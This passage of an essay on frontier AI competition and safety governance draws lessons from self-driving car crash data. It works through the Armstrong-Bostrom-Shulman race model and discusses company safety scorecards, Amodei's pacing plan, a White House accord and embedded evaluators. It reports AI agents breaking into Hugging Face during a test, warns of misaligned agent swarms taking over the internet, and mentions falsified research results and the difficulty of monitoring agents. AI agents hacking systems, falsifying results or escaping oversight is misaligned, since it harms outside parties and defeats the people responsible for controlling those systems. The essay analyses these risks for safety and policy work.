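The peer-reviewed *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025) covers 56.7 million miles without a human driver. It compares Waymo's rates for 11 types of crash with human benchmarks, which it builds from police-reported crashes and state mileage data. At intersections, Waymo's cars had 96% fewer crashes with reported injuries than the human benchmark, according to ScienceBlog's *Waymo Study Shows 96% Crash Reduction at Intersections*.

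An independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by insurers, reached a similar overall conclusion, reported in *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). During the study period, 2021 to 2024, self-driving companies had to report many minor incidents that ordinary drivers never would, which complicated the comparison with human drivers. The researchers removed duplicates and irrelevant cases, which left 736 crashes across all companies. They then judged which of these a reasonable person would have reported to the police. For example, they counted any crash in which an airbag deployed, but usually not one in which somebody complained of pain and then left the scene.

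This left 64 driverless Waymo crashes in about 50 million miles, or roughly 1.3 per million. The rate was 68% below that of human drivers in the same places, which implies that people had about four per million. The result depends only modestly on the researchers' judgement. If they had wrongly excluded as many Waymo crashes as they counted, Waymo's rate would still be about 36% below the human rate. People also don't report around half of all crashes, which makes human drivers look safer than they are.

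Waymo's cars had 76% fewer crashes than human drivers in Phoenix and 35% fewer in San Francisco. Streetsblog USA's *Report Waymo surpasses the way too low human driver safety bar* (2026) suggests that the San Francisco figure may reflect inconsistencies in what counts as a reportable crash. In Austin, Waymo's crash rate was 4% higher than that of human drivers, but the sample was small. The human average includes drunk and exhausted drivers, so a car can crash less often than the average and still crash more often than a careful driver.

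Waymo's own newer figures, which are not peer-reviewed, cover more than 220 million miles through March 2026. They show 94% fewer crashes with serious injuries or deaths than expected with human drivers, a reduction of 45, as EVwire's *Waymo safety update 220 million miles 94 percent fewer crashes* reports. This implies about three crashes instead of 48. Even this distance is too short to measure deaths alone well, because the US has only a little over one road death per 100 million miles.

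The record supports Waymo's approach as a whole, but it doesn't show how much the extra sensors, the software, and limiting the service to certain cities each contributed.

### What carries over to frontier models

The problem of inattentive supervisors applies most directly to AI agents. The NTSB cites research showing that people are worse at noticing a machine's failures when those failures are rare. Somebody who approves an AI agent's actions may stop reading them closely after hundreds of harmless ones. A developer that relies on human approval should therefore test whether its reviewers catch mistakes, for instance by planting some.

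False alarms also put pressure on AI developers to weaken their safeguards, because a monitor that keeps interrupting legitimate work is as unwelcome as a car that brakes for shadows. When Uber resumed testing, it kept the stronger braking and lowered the cars' speed. An AI developer could similarly keep a strict monitor and give its agents fewer permissions until the false alarms become tolerable. Uber made this change only after a death, much as OpenAI cut off its agents' internet access only after they had broken into Hugging Face.

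The comparison is much weaker when it comes to how outsiders learn about failures. A car crash happens in one place, usually in view of other people, and leaves damage that investigators can examine. Analysts can calculate crashes per mile and compare the rate with that of human drivers. An AI model's falsified research result may go unnoticed, and analysts have no agreed unit, like the mile, for measuring failure rates across the many kinds of work models do. The worst harm people fear from frontier models might happen only once, so developers could not wait for enough cases to calculate a rate.

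Authorities can also stop cars more easily than AI models. Arizona ended Uber's testing there with a single instruction. A government could order a company to switch off a model that runs on the company's own servers, but it could not recall copies of a model whose weights anyone can download.

Even with these advantages, regulators left large gaps. When Uber tested in Arizona, the state did not require companies to apply for approval or explain how they would manage the risk. Federal safety assessments were voluntary. Companies must report crashes but not mileage, so the insurance institute could calculate a crash rate for Waymo, which publishes its driverless miles, but not for Cruise or Zoox. The same gap affects AI incidents, because outsiders would need the number of agent runs to turn the number of organisations OpenAI has notified about its agents into a rate.

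## How competition changes the choice

Waymo kept its expensive sensors while Tesla removed radar, and both have stayed in business. Many AI developers believe they have less freedom to choose, because the first company to build a very powerful system may gain a lasting advantage. If so, a company that slows down for safety may lose its lead to a less careful one. A mathematical model from 2013 makes this argument precise enough to check.

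### The race model

In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) model several teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c* and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works as intended with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

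Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is its enmity towards the rival. At *e* = 0 the team doesn't care who wins, and at *e* = 1 it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose two teams know each other's capability, and the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the rival can let it win, which is worth *s*(1 − *e*) to the rival, or cut its own safety to just below *s* − Δ and win, which is worth about *s* − Δ. The rival does better by undercutting if *s* − Δ > *s*(1 − *e*), which simplifies to *s* > Δ/*e*. The leader can therefore choose a safety level of at most Δ/*e* without being undercut, or complete safety if Δ is at least *e*.

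With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.5, the leader can set its safety level *s* no higher than 0.4 without losing the race, which leaves a 60% chance of disaster. If it chose 0.6, the rival would get 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3 by letting it win and almost 0.4 by undercutting it. The rival would win with a safety level just under 0.4, so the leader's extra caution would lose it the race without making the winning AI any safer.

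Anthropic's promise to delay only while it has a significant lead follows the same logic. In this example, a lead of 0.5 would allow complete safety, as would a lead of 0.2 if enmity fell to 0.2. This is why Armstrong and his co-authors recommend building trust, sharing discoveries and merging projects.

### More teams and more information

To study races in general, Armstrong and colleagues draw each team's capability at random between 0 and µ. A high µ means that skill matters much more than cutting corners. They look for a Nash equilibrium, in which no team can do better by changing only its own safety level. With µ = 2 and *e* = 1, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

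| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, not even its own | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 33.3% | 66.7% |
| Everyone's capability | 41.7% | 67.2% |

Extra teams usually make the race more dangerous. When capabilities are public, this is because the top two teams tend to be closer together. The average gap between them is µ/(*n* + 1) for *n* teams, so with µ = 2 it falls from 0.67 with two teams to 0.33 with five. An exception occurs when teams know only their own capability and µ is high, because only weak teams then take risks, and the best of many teams is seldom weak.

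In the race model, knowing more about capabilities can, surprisingly, increase the danger. Disaster is always least likely when no team knows any team's capability, including its own. But making every team's capability public can be safer than letting each team know only its own. With two teams and both µ and *e* at 0.5, the chance of disaster is 78% if each team knows only its own capability and 67% if each knows both.

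This does not mean that AI companies should keep secrets from each other. Teams in the race model may lack information about capability, but they never hold false beliefs about it. A real company could be 0.5 ahead and believe it is only 0.1 ahead. With enmity of 0.5, it would choose a safety level of 0.2 when its actual lead allowed complete safety, and accurate information would remove the danger. The result also applies only to information about capability. Information about a rival's precautions could help companies reach an agreement, and Armstrong's team warns that secrecy can hinder the trust this requires.

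### Where the assumptions fail

Safety precautions do not always slow a developer down. Better methods of safety training, for example, avoid most of the loss in reasoning ability. Loose containment slowed OpenAI down, because the company had to pause training after its agents broke into Hugging Face. If precautions slow a team half as much as the race model assumes, its score is *c* − *s*/2, and the leader in the earlier example can choose a safety level of 0.8 instead of 0.4 without falling behind. Research that reduces this slowdown therefore helps even when companies keep racing. It helps less with precautions that consist of waiting, such as giving outside testers more weeks with a model.

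Some customers pay for safety. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic's focus on safety has helped it win large business customers, because many of its precautions against catastrophe also make its models more reliable and easier to control. But other customers want less caution. According to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), Anthropic gave up a Pentagon contract when it refused to allow unrestricted use of its model. ChatGPT users also preferred a flattering version of GPT-4o to a more candid one.

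Dario Amodei argues that competition for staff can favour safety too. When a candidate joins Anthropic because of a responsible practice, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice after a few people tell them this. He calls this a "race to the top" and admits that it works best for a leading company, whose progress also speeds up everyone else. Zvi likes the idea but points out that candidates who want to fit in at Anthropic may exaggerate how much a practice mattered to them. He also thinks that even the top of this race is far from safe enough.

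No company has won everything so far. OpenAI and Anthropic both sell frontier models and overtake each other within months. If coming second is nearly as good as winning, enmity (*e*) is small and each company can put more into safety. But close competition also makes leads small. Even with enmity of 0.1, a company with a lead of 0.02 can sustain a safety level of only 0.2. Companies may also expect a decisive winner in future, if self-improving AI systems turn a small lead into a large one.

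The race model is too optimistic because it assumes a team gets nothing after a disaster, as if the team suffered the full damage. Much of the harm from a real accident would fall on outsiders. If a disaster left each team with 0.5 instead of 0, the safety level in the original example would fall from 0.4 to 0.2. Holding companies liable for damage encourages more safety. Amodei wants them to remain liable when they fail to take reasonable care, even if they have complied with every AI law. Zvi agrees but does not think liability alone is enough, and the largest harms would exceed what any company could pay.

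The race model also leaves out the harm a company can cause well before anyone wins, as when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test. In the model, the only danger comes when the winner switches on its AI.

### Ten choices in a row

Companies face the choice between speed and safety repeatedly. If a company makes ten independent choices and takes the safe option 90% of the time, the chance that all ten are safe is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. It would have to choose safely about 99% of the time to raise that chance to 90%. If five companies each make ten such choices at the 90% rate, the chance that all 50 are safe is about 0.5%.

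These choices are unlikely to be independent, because the same managers make many of them under the same pressure. Suppose a company makes the safe choice 98% of the time in a calm year and 58% of the time in a year when a rival is close behind. If four years in five are calm, the average is still 90%. The chance that all ten choices in a year are safe rises to about 65%, but almost all of that comes from the calm years. In a year of close competition, it is about 0.4%. A good average record can therefore be a poor guide to how a company will behave in the years that matter most.

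Companies can also reverse some bad choices before they do harm. If a company catches and corrects 80% of its unsafe choices in time, each choice ends badly 2% of the time, and the chance of making ten choices without harm rises to 82%. OpenAI was able to withdraw its flattering update within days, but a developer that publishes a model's weights can't take them back. Companies also have to notice a fault before they can correct it, so the decline in readable reasoning is a problem for every later choice.

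The calculation also overstates the risk where safeguards back each other up. If harm requires three independent safeguards to fail and each fails 10% of the time, the risk is 0.1%. But competition tends to weaken several safeguards at once. Uber, for example, had weakened three before the crash in Tempe.

### Scores across companies

Some researchers have scored many companies against the same list to measure how often companies keep their word, which individual cases can't show. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, examined 16 companies that had signed eight commitments on safety, security and public trust. Most of the companies signed in 2023. The team turned the commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company has a programme to detect insider threats. Two researchers separately answered each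 question from what the companies had published by the end of 2024, and the team settled their disagreements.

The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80% and Google with 77%, while Apple came last with 13%. Scores were worst for protecting model weights from theft, where 11 companies got zero and the average was 17%. (The results section gives 22.9%, but the individual scores it describes average 17%.) Every company reported what its models could do, which also helps to sell them. Only Anthropic showed that it had an insider-threat detection programme, which customers never see.

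The companies had promised to publish information for only one of the eight commitments, so a zero often means that a company disclosed nothing, and good security partly depends on disclosing little. Fourteen companies got full marks for labelling AI-made images and sound, though many of them made no models that generate either. The two researchers initially agreed on 75.6% of the answers. Since guessing would produce agreement about half the time, this suggests that many of the commitments were too vague to score consistently. The study also doesn't compare what the companies did with what they would have done without signing.

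The newer AI Safety Index relies more on expert judgement. For the summer 2026 edition, the Future of Life Institute gathered evidence on nine companies under 37 headings, and seven outside experts graded them from A to F. Anthropic got a C+ (2.66 on a scale where an A is 4.0), OpenAI a C (2.28) and Google DeepMind a C (2.01). Meta got a D+, the Chinese companies Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud each got a D−, and xAI, DeepSeek and the French company Mistral failed. OpenAI had a C+ six months earlier. No company got more than a D+ for its plans to prevent an existential catastrophe.

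The reviewers also found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped promises to pause. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) treats this as a sign that the voluntary system is eroding before governments have replaced it.

The grades have weaknesses. The reviewers chose how much weight to give each heading, and not all of them graded every area. The institute keeps their individual grades confidential, so readers can't see how much they disagreed. Only five of the companies answered the institute's survey, and it could not verify their answers. The institute campaigns on AI risk, and two of its headings cover whether a company answered the survey and whether it endorsed a call to prohibit superintelligence for now. The evidence stops at June 3, before the attack on Hugging Face and the release of GPT-6 Astra.

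Despite their different methods, both studies put OpenAI, Anthropic and Google at the top. The scores fit the race model, in which a leader can take more safety precautions than a team that is struggling to catch up. If competition simply rewarded carelessness, the leaders should be among the worst. But large companies also have more staff to write and publish policies, and publishing them raises a company's score in both studies. Neither study measures what a company does when a safeguard would delay a launch.

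### Amodei's proposal to slow down together

By mid-2026, Anthropic and OpenAI had endorsed the option of slowing or pausing frontier development, and the head of Google DeepMind had said he would support a pause. The Future of Life Institute found that all three made their support conditional on companies in several countries, including China, stopping at the same time under terms they could verify. None of the companies offered to go first or defined what would start or end a pause.

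On September 12, Amodei (2026) offered in *We Must Pace the Frontier* to take one step alone. He had thought a pause made little sense in 2023, because models were then too weak for researchers to learn much from them about deception or loss of control. He still opposes a halt, but he changed his mind about slowing down because AI had begun to speed up its own development and the attack on Hugging Face had shown what a swarm of misaligned agents might do. He feared that within 6 to 12 months such a swarm could take over much of the internet.

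Amodei's plan has three steps:

1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators the access an employee would have, so that they can check whether it follows its own safety practices.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
3. Democratic governments seek similar agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

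The race model helps explain why the evaluators come first. In the example with a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.5, suppose both teams agree to complete safety. The leader still wins, and its expected payoff rises from 0.4 to 1, while the rival's rises from 0.2 to 0.5. But if the leader keeps its word, the rival can secretly cut its safety to just under 0.8, win the race and raise its expected payoff to almost 0.8. Both teams want the agreement, but neither can rely on it unless somebody can check the other's precautions.

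The second step is legally difficult, as Amodei acknowledges, and needs government support. Competition law generally forbids rivals from agreeing to hold back their products. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that he suggested companies start setting standards voluntarily in the meantime, since laws take time. He also wants to keep advanced chips from China so that the United States could slow down without losing its lead.

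Sam Altman agreed with the need to slow down and promised that OpenAI would admit evaluators too. Elon Musk of xAI wrote "Dario is right" but added that research itself was unlikely to slow, although companies could keep new capabilities from the public, as Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports. Keeping capabilities from the public would do little about AI that speeds up its own development, because that happens inside the companies. xAI had raised $20 billion to expand faster, according to Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started*.

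### The White House accord

On September 29, President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Trump described the new approach as "self-policing". Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) points out that he had moved in the opposite direction in June, towards closer oversight, when he ordered a voluntary scheme for the government to examine frontier models before release.

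The companies promised to monitor their models during training and use, including for unintended hacking. They also promised that an internal team would check that this monitoring works, an outside auditor would check it independently, and a board committee would oversee both. The accord creates no common auditor or standard test, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, though the companies agreed to meet and develop standards.

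Two gaps limit what the accord can do about competition. The outside auditor assesses whether a company's controls are "operating as intended", according to The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*, so a company with weak controls that work as designed could pass. Each company also chooses its own auditor, so it can look for a lenient one. The Decoder reports that Anthropic had earlier proposed a legal remedy for this, a rating and assignment system that would match evaluators to companies.

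The accord also sets no limit on how fast companies develop their models. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, had objected to an industry-wide slowdown, but he called the accord "a significant positive step". His support is understandable because Meta can add audits and a board committee without delaying a model. For the same reason, the accord is weak evidence that its signatories would accept a slowdown.

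### Evaluators inside the companies

Anthropic carried out Amodei's first step on October 15. It gave six people from METR an office, company computers and similar access to internal tools as its own risk staff have. METR can publish its findings without Anthropic's approval, but Anthropic can require it to redact customer data, legally privileged material and some details of model architecture, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. METR can say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

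METR is the only organisation with this much access. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) describes two lower tiers. Evaluators in the middle tier get less information but can still publish freely. Those in the lowest tier, such as the biosecurity group SecureBio, do narrower reviews and need Anthropic's approval to publish.

METR's staff do not normally see the architecture of Anthropic's models. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* reports that Anthropic withholds it because evaluators may also work for its competitors and could leak the details. Anthropic says it will generally try to share them when there is a strong enough reason. The concern about leaks is understandable, but the dispute over GPT-6 Astra was about architecture. An evaluator who can't see how a model's layers run can't confirm its opaque serial depth, which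 is how much reasoning it could do without writing anything down.

Some security specialists doubt that METR's team of six can do the job. Anthropic compares METR's staff to the examiners that regulators place inside large banks. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs replies that banks get whole teams of examiners backed by decades of practice. He expects METR's team to spend most of its time keeping up with the documents. METR can at least choose the most important questions, and it doesn't need to read everything to find a serious fault.

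METR has also shown that it will criticise Anthropic. In May, before it had this access, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report and judged that the report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because Anthropic had relied on a staff survey that METR thought provided little evidence about the overall risk.

OpenAI followed with its own agreements in November. Neither company has to keep its evaluators, and no outside authority can act on what they find. Publication also gives rivals information about capability, such as METR's estimate of how much AI has accelerated Anthropic's research. In the race model, such information can make a close race more dangerous unless the companies also agree on safety.

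The second and third steps have hardly begun. In November Amodei proposed a law that would require risk assessments, audits and embedded evaluators, limit how fast AI can improve itself, and control the pace of frontier development. It would let states go further in most areas. Zvi supports the idea but warns that companies could easily game the risk assessments. Internationally, the United States has set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which is far from an agreement on pace.

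The American government can already stop a release. In June, the Commerce Department used export controls to suspend Anthropic's Fable 5 within days of its launch, the Future of Life Institute reports, and similar restrictions later applied to OpenAI's Sol. An order covering every company removes the fear of being undercut, at least among the companies it can reach. But the task force that Trump announced on October 4 to coordinate federal policy has the stated aim of keeping the United States ahead in AI.
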